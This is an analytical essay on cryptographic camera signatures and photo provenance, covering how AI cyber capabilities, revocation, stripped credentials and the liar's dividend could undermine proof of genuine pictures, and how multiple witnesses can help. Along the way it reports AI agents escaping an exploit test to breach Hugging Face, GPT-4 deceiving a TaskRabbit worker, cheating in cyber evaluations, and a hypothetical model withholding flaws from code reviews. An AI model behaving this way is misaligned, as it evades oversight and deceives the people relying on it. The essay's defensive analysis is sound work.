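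AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, probably for the fastest run.

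Eight months earlier, the best model had struggled with a much easier network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI calls the Zero Energy result "a floor, not a ceiling", because more money or better tools might improve it. But the test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Nobody was watching the network, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against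 treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Zero Energy is good evidence that an AI can now move through a network cheaply, but much weaker evidence that it can get in from outside or stay hidden. In Irregular's exercises on evading detection, Astra scored 52% and its predecessor 51%.

Attackers may not need new methods to break in. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* cites the NCSC's finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

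In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could write exploits when they escaped from the test and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible, so the attack did not stay hidden for long.

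An intruder who controls an issuer's network would still have to get a false certificate signed. Issuers can keep their root keys offline and require several employees to be present whenever the keys are used, which a remote attacker can't get around without accomplices. The keys for everyday certificates are more exposed because software has to approve the requests. If 10 million phones each need five certificates a day, that is 50 million requests, too many for employees to approve. A public log of certificates would then be the main way for outsiders to notice a false one.

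### Attacks that need hands

An AI running on a server can't hold an antenna against a chip, but it could replace much of the expertise behind an attack like Roche's on the Infineon chips, where most of the work was finding the method. If an AI planned and analysed the measurements, more people with €10,000 worth of equipment might succeed. That is a guess, since none of these evaluations reports an AI extracting a key from a secure element. The attacker would still need the camera.

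An AI would have to persuade or hire people to do physical work. In a safety test that OpenAI described when it released GPT-4 in 2023, the model got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. Researchers had helped it considerably, including with using the website. The test shows that a model could deceive a stranger about a small, harmless job, which is much easier than getting a stranger to commit a crime.

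Human recruiters have used the internet to arrange arson, which is harder than hiring people to stage a scene. In March 2024, arsonists attacked a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. The organiser had taken the job from contacts of the Russian mercenary group Wagner on Telegram, a messaging service, and found other people to start the fire. An AI could write the recruiting messages and pay people. It could also divide the work so that someone delivering rubble to a riverbank for a staged scene thinks it is for a film.

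Helpers who are cheap to recruit can still talk or be caught, though. Police caught the organiser of the London fire and the men who started it. Each extra helper on a staged bridge collapse is another person who might recognise the rubble in the news. The AI's advantage is greatest for small jobs, such as photographing a television or filming two actors in an office, because these need few helpers.

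### One adversary with flaws in several makers' products

AI could change the editor's position most by making different makers' products more likely to fail together. A team that spends a year on Nikon's firmware learns little about Apple's sensor, so an attacker who can forge Nikon signatures usually can't forge Apple's. Copies of one AI can study both at once, and whoever controls the AI can keep every flaw the copies find. At $168 a run, the $500,000 assumed earlier for a secret phone exploit would pay for almost 3,000 runs of the Zero Energy kind. Phone exploits may take longer to find, but the attacker would not need to hire new experts to move on to another maker's product.

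A single AI model can search for flaws in many kinds of systems. In tests by OpenAI and Irregular, Astra found previously unknown flaws in browser software, an operating system, a database program and a mobile device.

Different brands also share components. Google Project Zero notes that the Dolby flaw in its Pixel 10 exploit chain existed across all of Android, and that adapting an earlier Pixel 9 exploit to the Pixel 10 was fairly straightforward. People found that flaw without AI. A capable AI could find additional flaws in products that have no components in common.

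A simple model shows how quickly a secret collection could grow. Suppose an adversary finds λ usable flaws a year in each maker's products, at random times, and each stays usable for T years. On average, the adversary then holds λT flaws per maker. If the makers' products are independent, the chance of holding at least one flaw for every one of m makers is

P = (1 − e<sup>−λT</sup>)<sup>m</sup>.

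If there are four device makers and each flaw lasts a year, a human team that finds one flaw per maker every two years has a 2.4% chance of being able to forge signatures from all four at a given moment. An AI that finds four flaws per maker every year has a 93% chance. These rates are invented, but they show that an eightfold increase in the discovery rate can make a rare coincidence normal.

The adversary can also wait to use the flaws until the day of the false bridge collapse. If nobody else uses them first, signatures from all four makers will have an excellent record up to that day. An editor who has measured a likelihood ratio of 1,000 from past forgeries would have no warning that it no longer applies. The photographer's Canon and the stranger's Pixel could both produce validly signed pictures of the same invented event.

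Nobody has shown that such a collection exists for cameras. But access to capable models is spreading. AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cybersecurity. The NCSC expects open models comparable to Astra to appear during 2027.

### What defenders can do with the same tools

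Makers can also use AI to search their products for flaws, and they have advantages over an attacker: they have the source code and design documents, they can check a camera before selling it, and one repair can protect every owner. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for approved defenders, many of whom had found that ordinary models refused to help them. OpenAI and Irregular are also reporting the flaws found by Astra to the people who can fix them.

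If makers and attackers run equally good models on the same code, they will often find the same flaws, so the outcome depends on who looks first and how quickly the repair reaches users. In the model with four makers, if each maker discovers a flaw on the same day as the AI adversary but needs 71 days to repair it and another 30 to get owners to update, the adversary's chance of holding a flaw for all four falls from 93% to 20%. If repair and updating take 30 days in total, the chance is 0.6%, which is lower than for the human team, so faster repair can more than cancel the AI's advantage.

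The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours. Camera makers are far from meeting that timeline, because many owners have to install firmware themselves and some never do.

Makers also have to trust the AI that checks their code. A deceptive model could report most flaws and withhold a few, and if four makers relied on it, it would be another source of common-mode failure. No published case shows a model doing this, but AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Makers could reduce the risk by using models from different developers and having people check some of the code independently.

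Another defence is to make the trusted software small enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, whose proof took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, the 68,000 lines in ProvCam would take about 156 person-years, though much of that code could probably be removed first. With AI, such proofs may take much less work, and a small program can check a finished proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

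A correct proof would mean that no AI, however capable, could find a bug in the part it covers. But the proof depends on the specification and the hardware. If Nikon's specification had allowed any raw file in a multiple exposure, a verified camera would still have signed the flying pug image. A proof about software also doesn't normally cover timing leaks, like those in the Infineon chips, or memory whose bits an attacker can flip.

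Keeping a camera offline is free and blocks remote attacks while the photographer is working, but it doesn't hinder a forger who owns the camera. An offline camera also misses security updates and can't immediately send a hash to an outside party, so the photographer loses some protection if someone later doubts the photo.

Attackers also risk exposing a hidden flaw each time they use it. If each forgery gives investigators a 1% chance of finding the flaw, there is a 37% chance that it will remain undiscovered after 100 forgeries. This gives attackers a reason to save the flaw for one important picture rather than sell signatures to the public. An AI that can easily find replacements has less reason to limit how often it uses each flaw.

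An attacker runs the greatest risk of exposing an exploit when using it on someone else's phone, because investigators can examine that phone afterwards. A forger who uses the exploit on their own phone publishes only the finished picture, which contains no exploit code. If the picture shows a collapsed bridge, an editor might prove that the bridge is still standing without learning which flaw to report or to whom.

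## How compromise casts doubt on genuine recordings

Suppose the bridge really did collapse, and an adversary wants the people who would respond to argue about it instead. The adversary can make the photographer's genuine picture look doubtful without forging a picture of an intact bridge. It also doesn't have to persuade everyone. If ten newsrooms each independently accept a genuine signed picture 91% of the time, all ten accept it 39% of the time. If each accepts it only half the time, all ten accept it about once in a thousand times.

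The adversary could publish a signed forgery so that people doubt every signature, provoke an issuer into revoking genuine pictures, strip the credentials from true images, or expose and frighten the people who take them.

### The liar's dividend

In 2019, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for what people gain by dismissing true evidence as fake. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) describes how it could work before the International Criminal Court. A commander shown a video of himself giving an unlawful order may say that somebody cloned his voice. The claim can help him even if the judges don't believe it, because it may delay the trial, force expensive disputes between experts and reduce the weight of the video. In Starling Lab's account of a mock trial (2025), a participant recalls that the questioning got stuck on how people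 can remove C2PA data and how hard it is to get a certificate, leaving no time for finer points.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured the effect in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal involving a politician who was no longer active. Some then saw the politician's false claim that the story was fake, while others saw no response. In one version of the claim, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents.

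In the two experiments that compared text with video, denials raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations after written reports. In the first, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. After videos, denials made no measurable difference in three of four comparisons and raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in the fourth. In a later text-only experiment, 44% of people who saw no denial believed the politician had made the offensive remark, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw one. Schiff and colleagues also found that fact-checking can eliminate the gain in support.

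The reassuring results for video may be out of date because the experiments ran in 2021 and 2022, before convincing AI video was widely available. In the first experiment, 22% of participants had never heard of deepfakes. By November 2022, when the only gain against video appeared, that share had fallen to 8%.

People can also dismiss genuine footage without anybody lying to them. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, contrasts a politician who alleged a deepfake to protect his reputation with the rumour that the commander Hemedti was dead. Supporters of the opposing army spread the rumour, but it also caught on because part of the public was emotionally inclined to believe it. A signature is unlikely to do much to persuade people who want a picture to be false.

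### One published forgery

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a probability, namely the chance that an unsigned recording is fake even though it has passed a deepfake detector. Let g be the share of recordings that are genuine, σ the share of genuine recordings with a signature, s the share of fakes that the detector catches, and f the share of genuine recordings that it wrongly flags. If no fake ever has a valid signature, Bayes' rule gives

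dividend = (1 − g)(1 − s) / [(1 − g)(1 − s) + g(1 − σ)(1 − f)].

The dividend here is the probability that a recording is fake even though a detector did not flag it. The model assumes that genuine and fake recordings are equally common, and that the detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If photographers sign a fifth of genuine recordings, the dividend for unsigned recordings is 21%. If they sign nine-tenths, it rises to 68%, so genuine unsigned recordings become easier to deny as signing spreads. The dividend for signed recordings is zero, but only because the model also assumes that fabricators cannot forge a signature.

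An adversary can publicly undermine the assumption that forgers rarely obtain signatures. Suppose readers think there is a 10% chance that forgers have an easy way to get them. With an easy method, 20% of fabrications are signed; without one, 0.02% are. Readers should then expect about 2% of fabrications to be signed. If 20% of genuine recordings are signed and the prior odds are even, a signed picture has a 91% chance of being genuine. A single forgery that proves the easy method exists lowers this to 50%, even for a genuine picture that nobody has altered.

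This much doubt is reasonable for the camera model that signed the forgery. Horshack's forged image of a flying pug gave people strong reason to doubt signatures from the Nikon Z6III, but almost no reason to doubt those from the Pixel. An adversary could spread the doubt further by publishing the forgery without revealing how it was made, so that nobody would know which other models are affected. An adversary that knew of flaws in several makers' products could also publish one forgery from each maker.

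Attackers can also use a flaw that is about to be fixed to discredit genuine pictures. Forgers need to keep the flaw secret, but publicizing it is what spreads doubt. An attacker who expects a repair next week could use the flaw quietly until then and publish it on the day a bridge collapses, so that people doubt the real pictures of the collapse.

Honest researchers such as Horshack and Buchanan cause some of the same doubt when they publish their forgeries. That doubt is not a good reason to keep the flaw secret, because forgers could then keep using it while readers kept trusting unreliable signatures.

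### Revocation as a weapon

Horshack did not intend for other Nikon owners' photographs to lose their proof of authenticity, but an adversary could deliberately force such a mass revocation by forging a few pictures and reporting the flaw anonymously. A company could do this to discredit photographs of its collapsed bridge, and the loss of proof for thousands of unrelated pictures would not deter it.

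Apple can limit a revocation to one sensor, which protects everyone else but makes it possible to target one photographer. A commenter on *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026) asked what would stop someone from compromising a journalist's device to invalidate all the evidence on it.

Such an attacker would need the journalist's phone for a while. They would have to disturb the original sensor so that Apple's scoring model rated its data as abnormal, and then have a series of pictures developed. Replacing the sensor wouldn't work, because Apple checks that the sensor and the phone belong together. Nobody has demonstrated this attack, and it may be difficult. If it worked, the journalist would have trouble appealing, because proving that the pictures were genuine might mean giving up the anonymity the system is meant to protect.

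In an experiment published by Feng and colleagues in 2023, 595 people in the United States and Britain judged media with provenance information. Participants sometimes disbelieved honest media when that information was incomplete or invalid. A validator could reduce this harm by stating why a certificate is revoked, because a notice that the camera model had a flaw is much less damaging to a photographer than a red cross alone.

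### Genuine pictures that arrive without credentials

Removing a manifest takes no skill, and social networks often do it themselves. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded output from ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The files carried standard provenance signals, but the platforms labelled only 61% of the files as AI-generated and "commonly" stripped the signals after upload. A 2026 test by the publication Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, found that YouTube labelled roughly half of such uploads, TikTok about a third and Instagram 14%. The tests used different files and sets of platforms, so they don't show whether labelling improved during the year.

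Both tests used AI-generated files, and neither measured the share of signed camera photographs that keep their manifests. That share may also be low, since C2PA uses the same kind of manifest for camera photographs and AI-generated files. If so, most people could see a copy of the bridge photographer's picture without credentials even if the adversary did nothing. The original file would still validate, but few readers will ask for it.

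An invisible watermark sometimes lets a validator find a stored copy of the manifest. Young and colleagues assessed 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and soft hashes, which match similar-looking pictures. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all of these depended on a valid manifest, either in the file or found through a watermark. The researchers expect advanced attackers, such as states, to be able to undermine all three methods.

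Young and colleagues also describe an attack that makes a genuine picture look synthetic without defeating any security measure. The attacker opens the photograph in an AI editing tool and changes an insignificant detail, perhaps a patch of sky. The tool then signs a manifest that correctly records that AI modified part of the picture. If a website reduces this to the label "AI", it discredits a photograph that is otherwise real. Young and colleagues recommend showing the original as a thumbnail and marking the edited area, so that readers can judge whether the edit matters.

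Some people want to discourage the removal of credentials by treating every picture without them as suspect. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that this works only if all content, synthetic or not, has credentials, websites everywhere preserve them, and nobody is acting as an adversary. At present the rule would do a lot of harm. Suppose readers believe that 90% of genuine pictures arrive with a valid signature, when the real figure is 20%, and that 2% of fabrications have one. With even prior odds, they would give an unsigned picture a 9% chance of being genuine, when the correct figure is 45%. An adversary benefits from that mistake whenever somebody strips the manifest from a genuine picture.

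### How labels change belief

Labels also affect how people judge items without one. In a 2020 experiment by psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, people were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines when none carried a warning. When some headlines did, people were willing to share 16.1% of the false headlines with a warning but 36.2% of those without. Readers apparently took the missing warning as a sign that somebody had checked the story. This is called the implied truth effect, and *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that it persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

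Pennycook and colleagues also tried marking some true headlines as verified. Willingness to share unmarked false headlines then fell to 26.9%, slightly below the level with no labels. Camera credentials resemble the "verified" mark more than the warning, so they may make people more sceptical of everything unlabelled. This scepticism would help against unsigned fakes but hurt genuine pictures that lost their credentials in an upload.

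Labels that say "AI" can lower belief directly, although the results vary. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes an experiment in which half of a representative sample of British adults saw a text labelled as AI-generated. The label reduced perceived accuracy but had limited broader effects. Earlier studies had mixed results, perhaps partly because they used volunteers. For images, *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews a study by Wittenberg and colleagues in which labels generally reduced belief. All the images in that study were both AI-generated and misleading, so it couldn't show how labelling affects belief in true claims with AI illustrations or false claims with ordinary photographs. Research that Rijsbosch and colleagues review suggests that labels can reduce belief in true claims made with AI content and increase belief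 in unlabelled misleading AI content.

In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, participants read the same Airbnb host profiles, all written by people. Labeling a profile as AI-written reduced trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI texts. An adversary that fills a platform with fakes may therefore also make a wrongly applied AI label more damaging.

Critics of camera signing fear that an imperfect system makes people more gullible. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that misleading promotion of C2PA may lead the public and policymakers to trust it too much. WITNESS raised a similar concern before C2PA existed, asking in its report *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019) what happens if checkmarks don't work, "or if they work too well".

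The experiments support this fear for labels that mark fakes but miss many of them. Rijsbosch and colleagues found in their audit that only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in sensitive contexts, such as elections, had a platform label. The implied truth effect could make the other two-thirds seem more credible. For camera signatures, the evidence points more towards excessive doubt. Feng and colleagues found that provenance information often made people distrust deceptive media, especially when it showed that a picture was a composite, but that faulty information also made them distrust some honest media.

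None of these experiments showed people a forgery with a valid camera signature, which is the case that worries critics most. People might well believe such a forgery, but the evidence doesn't support the general claim that signing makes people gullible. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) makes the more defensible claim that provenance can raise confidence in verified recordings but doesn't guarantee that fakes disappear. It suggests using provenance first where authenticity matters most, such as for election information and court evidence.

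### Exposing the people who record

The adversary may find it easier to stop the photographer from publishing than to discredit the picture afterwards. A photographer who expects a signature to let the police find them may leave signing disabled or not take the picture.

Accusations of fakery add to this pressure. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) warns that people may have to reveal private information, such as raw sensor data or location traces, to rebut claims that their recording is a deepfake. By calling the bridge photograph fake, the adversary could get the photographer to publish the details it needs to find them.

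Kaye and Dixon examined how much C2PA itself can reveal. Manifests can contain precise locations and details about the creator, and extensions can connect them to commercial and government identity systems. The standard lets people remove some sensitive assertions but not others. Under its guidance, people should be able to opt in, though Kaye and Dixon point out that a product could override this. In a document on harms that they quote, C2PA acknowledges that states could misuse the system and that removed information "may still be accessible" in some cases. Their research ended in mid-2025, before the Pixel 10 and Reference Image, so it is better evidence of what the standard permits than of what these phones do.

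Both phones hide the link between one photographer's pictures from the public, but they differ in what the company can find out.

| | Camera with one certificate | Pixel 10 | Apple Reference Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can strangers link two pictures by their signatures? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the company link them? | Yes | Not if single-use certificates work as described | Yes, through its revocation record |
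| Who can refuse to certify new pictures? | The issuer, once the certificate expires | Google, once the stored certificates run out | Apple, for any picture |

Schneier wrote that Apple's system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone, and one of his readers objected that Apple says the opposite. Apple promises only that an outside observer can't tell whether two reference images came from the same device. Apple itself can tell from its private revocation record, and it has another record of which sensor went into which phone. Someone who obtained both records and a list of customers could probably trace a picture to the phone's buyer. Viewers have better privacy because their phones check for revoked pictures against a list stored on the device, so nobody else learns which picture they are looking at.

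Unlinkable signatures don't prevent someone from linking the pictures themselves. Tiny differences between a sensor's pixels leave a faint, fixed pattern in every photograph, and forensic experts have long used it to match photographs to cameras. Someone with a few pictures from the photographer's public account could look for the same pattern in the bridge photograph. Apple does very little processing on a reference image, which may make the pattern easier to find.

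### The power to refuse certification

As more people come to expect signatures, whoever can withhold one gains power over which pictures they believe. The first dilemma WITNESS listed in 2019 was who might be excluded. Help Net Security reported that regulatory requirements kept Reference Image out of China at launch. A photographer in Shanghai therefore can't offer the same proof as one in New York with the same phone, for reasons unrelated to either picture.

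It is harder for a company to refuse one person if it doesn't know whose picture it is certifying. A government could still learn from a shop or a mobile network which phone a journalist uses, and order the company to stop serving that phone. On a Pixel, the journalist could keep signing for as long as the stored certificates lasted. On an Apple device, a refusal would take effect at once, because Apple's servers have to develop every reference image. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports a related objection from developers, that the promise of anonymity also depends on Apple's cloud.

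If Apple refused a journalist, the journalist could send the editor the undeveloped negative instead. But another of Schneier's readers quotes Apple's support pages as warning that such a file may contain the phone's serial number and the full frame the sensor recorded, including parts the photographer zoomed in to leave out.

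## What several independent witnesses can still establish

Even if Nikon has revoked a photographer's certificate, or Apple refuses to serve them, other people with phones were probably at the bridge too. Any one device might produce a false record, so the editor can ask how likely it is that all of them did so together.

### How often several devices fail together

Suppose an adversary has a 10% chance of making any particular phone sign falsely because of a weakness in that phone alone, such as a missed update or an hour in a thief's hands. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the adversary has a class break, which works on every phone from that maker. Both numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. With p for the first chance, c for the second and n phones from one maker, the chance that the adversary can make all of them lie is

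c + (1 − c)p<sup>n</sup>.

| Phones | Chance that all can be made to lie |
|---|---|
| One | 14.5% |
| Three from one maker | 5.1% |
| Five from one maker | 5.0% |
| One from each of three makers | 0.3% |
| Two from each of three makers | 0.02% |

A fourth or fifth phone from the same maker adds almost no assurance, because there is still a 5% chance of a class break that compromises them all. With one phone from each of three makers, the chance that all three are compromised is only 0.145<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.3%.

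That last figure is correct only if the makers fail independently. Phones of different brands may share a chip, an operating system or signing software, and one AI may know of flaws in all of them. If there is a 2% chance of such a shared failure, the chance for three makers rises from 0.3% to 2.3%, and adding more makers cannot bring it below 2%. What the devices have in common therefore matters more than how many there are. A Pixel and a Samsung phone both run Android, while a Canon camera and an iPhone share much less.

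The editor also has to decide what to do when recordings disagree. If the newspaper prints a story only when all three phones support it, an adversary can suppress a true story by controlling just one of them. With three makers and the same numbers, the chance of that is 37%. If two out of three are enough, the chance of suppressing a true story falls to 5.7%, but the chance of forging a false one rises from 0.3% to 5.7%. Instead of relying on a vote, the newspaper can treat a contradictory recording as a reason to send a reporter.

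### Three phones can belong to one forger

A forger can buy phones from three makers, point them at the same television and send in the results under three names. The editor then has only one independent witness. Every phone works as designed, so the arithmetic above doesn't apply.

Recordings from different places are harder to fake together, because a single arrangement of objects must be consistent with all of them. If one video shows a lamp-post to the left of a pillar, the view from the opposite bank has to fit the same positions on a map. The sound must also fit. It travels at about 340 metres a second, so a phone 170 metres from the bridge should record the sound of the crash half a second after the picture shows the impact, and a phone 510 metres away should record it 1.5 seconds after. The editor can measure this delay without trusting either phone's clock.

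A capable AI could build a three-dimensional model of the bridge collapse and calculate every view and delay from it, but it couldn't dictate what people outside its control say they saw. The editor should therefore look for witnesses instead of relying on those who come forward, for example by sending a reporter to knock on doors along the opposite bank. Many people should have noticed a busy bridge falling at two in the afternoon, so finding only three who did would be a strong reason to doubt the story.

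### Shadows, weather and landmarks

Some evidence in a picture doesn't depend on any device maker's signing key. On level ground, an object's height divided by the length of its shadow gives the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. Suppose a picture said to have been taken on 7 October, at 52 degrees north, shows a 10-metre lamp-post with a 12-metre shadow, which puts the sun at about 40 degrees. At that latitude and date, the sun gets no higher than about 32.5 degrees, so the shadow should be at least 15.7 metres long. The picture must have been taken at another time of year, between late March and mid-September, or somewhere nearer the equator.

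Investigators can also compare the skyline in a photograph with satellite images, or check weather records for heavy rain when the road looks dry. These checks work on a copy that has lost its manifest, and they are good at catching an old photograph with a new caption. They are weaker against a forger who makes a new picture, because the sun's position, the weather records and most street views are public. The forger can use AI to match these details, including the length of a shadow, without extra effort.

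Details that nobody had published when the picture arrived are more useful. Suppose the editor receives a picture at 14:10 that shows a red lorry with a broken headlight on the eastern span, and a reporter finds that lorry there at 16:00. A forger could hardly have known about the lorry without someone at the bridge. But someone at the bridge could still have altered another part of the picture, such as the company name on a crane.

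### Matching a picture to its sensor

If the photographer still has the phone, an examiner can test whether its sensor took the picture. Small manufacturing flaws make each pixel read slightly too high or too low by a fixed fraction K, so a pixel that receives light X outputs roughly (1 + K)·X plus random noise. K differs from pixel to pixel, and the pattern of K values is the sensor's photo response non-uniformity, or PRNU.

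To estimate K, the examiner takes perhaps 20 pictures with the phone, smooths each with a noise filter and subtracts the smoothed version from the original. Averaging what remains cancels most of the random noise and leaves the estimate. The examiner then extracts the noise from the disputed picture and measures how well it matches the estimate. The usual score is the squared correlation when the two patterns are aligned, divided by the average squared correlation when one is shifted. Unrelated patterns typically score around 1, and examiners have often treated anything above 60 as a match.

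This used to work very well. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río, 2025) cites a test on more than a million images from 6,896 cameras. At a threshold of 60, the test recognised 97.6% of true matches and gave one false alarm in 100,000, a likelihood ratio of almost 98,000.

Modern phones process pictures so heavily that they add patterns of their own, which every phone of the same model may share. *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* (Loison, Bammey and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 recent phones, including the Pixel 10 Pro and iPhone 17 Pro Max, and compared each picture with phones of the same model and software version. Limiting false matches to 5% required thresholds between 213 and 2,652 instead of 60, and the usual score then recognised the right phone in only 11.2% to 52.5% of cases, depending on the group.

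The remedy is to subtract the picture's average score against the other phones in the group from its score against each phone. In an invented example, a picture scores 900 against the phone that took it and 800, 820 and 780 against three others. All four scores would pass the old threshold. After the subtraction, the right phone scores 100 and the highest-scoring wrong phone about −7. In the experiment, this raised the recognition rate to between 44% and 93.8%.

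The best of those results corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 19, which is useful but far below 98,000. No group contained more than six phones, and the method assumes that the right phone is among the candidates, when the editor often wants to find out whether it is. Loison and colleagues say that the method is not yet suitable for real cases.

Keeping the phone helps because new raw pictures taken with it can give a better estimate of K. Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río found that several Samsung models shared a diagonal pattern so strong that the usual test couldn't tell the phones apart. When they estimated K from new raw pictures taken with one of these phones, they got no false matches and still recognised 94% of its ordinary pictures. This method can't be used if the photographer has sold the phone or if the phone can't save raw files.

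Portrait mode causes a similar problem on iPhones, because Apple adds artificial noise to the blurred background. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez, 2025) describes a method that detects this noise and excludes the areas containing it. On eight iPhones, the method recognised 77% of true matches on average, with 1.1% false matches.

Sensor matching doesn't catch a photographed screen, since the real sensor took that picture too. It also fails against a forger who has collected a few dozen of the photographer's published pictures, because the forger can estimate K from them and add it to a fake.

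### Originals, custody and people who can answer questions

Lawyers had to deal with doubtful recordings long before cameras could sign them. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), a guide from the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR), covers material that investigators find in public online sources. It divides the work into online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. For the bridge, this would mean searching for more recordings, deciding which ones deserve attention, and saving each file with its hash, web address and time of collection before anyone interprets it.

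A court also usually wants a chain of custody, a record of who held each item, when, and what they did with it. OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol* warns that courts can't treat material as reliable if investigators collected or preserved it unsoundly. The photographer could seal the memory card in a numbered bag and hand it to a lawyer, and both could sign the log. The editor would work from a copy. These steps don't help if the picture was already false when the photographer sealed the bag.

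The newsroom system that Starling Lab built is a digital version of this log. It registers every edit on Hedera, a public ledger outside the newsroom, so an employee who later wanted to hide an edit would have to explain the entry. Someone who controlled the newsroom's software at the time of the edit could still have recorded it falsely.

The eyeWitness to Atrocities app combines capture with secure custody of the footage. The International Bar Association's *IBA-founded eyeWitness to Atrocities marks ten years of capturing evidence* reports that the association created the project in 2015 and that LexisNexis hosts the footage on a secure server. According to RELX's *eyeWitness to Atrocities App*, the Android app records the time, GPS position, sensor readings and nearby Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices, then encrypts everything and sends it to the project when the user submits it. Users had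 made more than 85,000 recordings by about the app's tenth anniversary, according to humanrightsdefenders.blog.

Wendy Betts, the project's director, said in *Mass atrocities?* that users can't manipulate the recorded time and place. That claim is probably too strong for a user with root access, because an app has to rely on Android for its readings. The list of nearby networks offers a further check. Two phones on the same bank should have detected many of the same networks, and a cheap device that fakes GPS signals doesn't change which networks a phone detects.

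In 2018, footage from the app reached a court for the first time. A military tribunal in the Democratic Republic of Congo tried two commanders of the FDLR, a Rwandan rebel group, for attacks in May 2012 that killed 14 people in the village of Lumenje and about 30 in the village of Kamananga. *New technology used in Congolese trial for first time* reports that the tribunal convicted both men of crimes against humanity and war crimes on 21 September and sentenced them to life in prison.

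The video was filmed five years after the crimes. WITNESS's *Use of Video Evidence leads to Justice in Democratic Republic of Congo* says that one of the lawyers on the case filmed mass graves during a visit in July 2017, and that the court saw an extract after checks for tampering. Even a perfect signature could have established only what the graves looked like that month. *Mass atrocities?* appeared before the written judgment was available, so its author couldn't say how much the footage had contributed to the verdict.

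Lawyers who worked on the case argue in Just Security's *Incorporating Digital Technology in the Investigation of International Crimes* that photographs and videos alone will never be enough for a successful prosecution. To prove a crime against humanity, for example, prosecutors have to show a widespread or systematic attack on civilians as well as the individual murders. The lawyers also say that any party may ask how the technology works, and that evidence may become inadmissible if nobody will explain it. Apple might face this difficulty with Reference Image, since it keeps the workings of its scoring model private.

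People who were there can describe things the recording doesn't show. The editor can question the photographer and the stranger separately about what the police did next, for example, or which way the wind was blowing. Honest accounts will differ in some details, so identical wording suggests a rehearsal. Witnesses can also be wrong, take money or give in to threats, and an AI could coach them well. An AI could also imitate them on a video call, so the interviews should take place in person.

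Questioning can expose photographers who are in danger. The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters* notes that the International Criminal Court's technical protocol calls for the identity of the source and the original author. A signature that hides the photographer's identity from the public can't also supply it to the court, so the photographer has to decide whether to trust the court with their name.

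### Keys that people exchange in person

A small group does not need a certificate issuer. Each member creates a key pair on a device that stays offline. The group then meets, and each member reads out a hash of their public key while the others compare it with a printed list. Later, a member can sign the statement "I stood on the east bank at 14:07 and saw the span fall", together with the hash of a video. The others can check the signature without relying on a camera maker or a trust list.

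Members need to compare enough of the 64 characters. If they check only the first eight, there are about 4.3 billion possibilities, and an attacker's computer could generate keys until one matches. Comparing 32 characters makes this search infeasible.

The keys establish which member's device signed a statement, but not whether the statement is true. Someone who steals the device or threatens its owner can obtain a valid signature. The stranger on the opposite bank isn't a member, so somebody from the group has to visit the stranger, take a statement and sign it as a record of that conversation.

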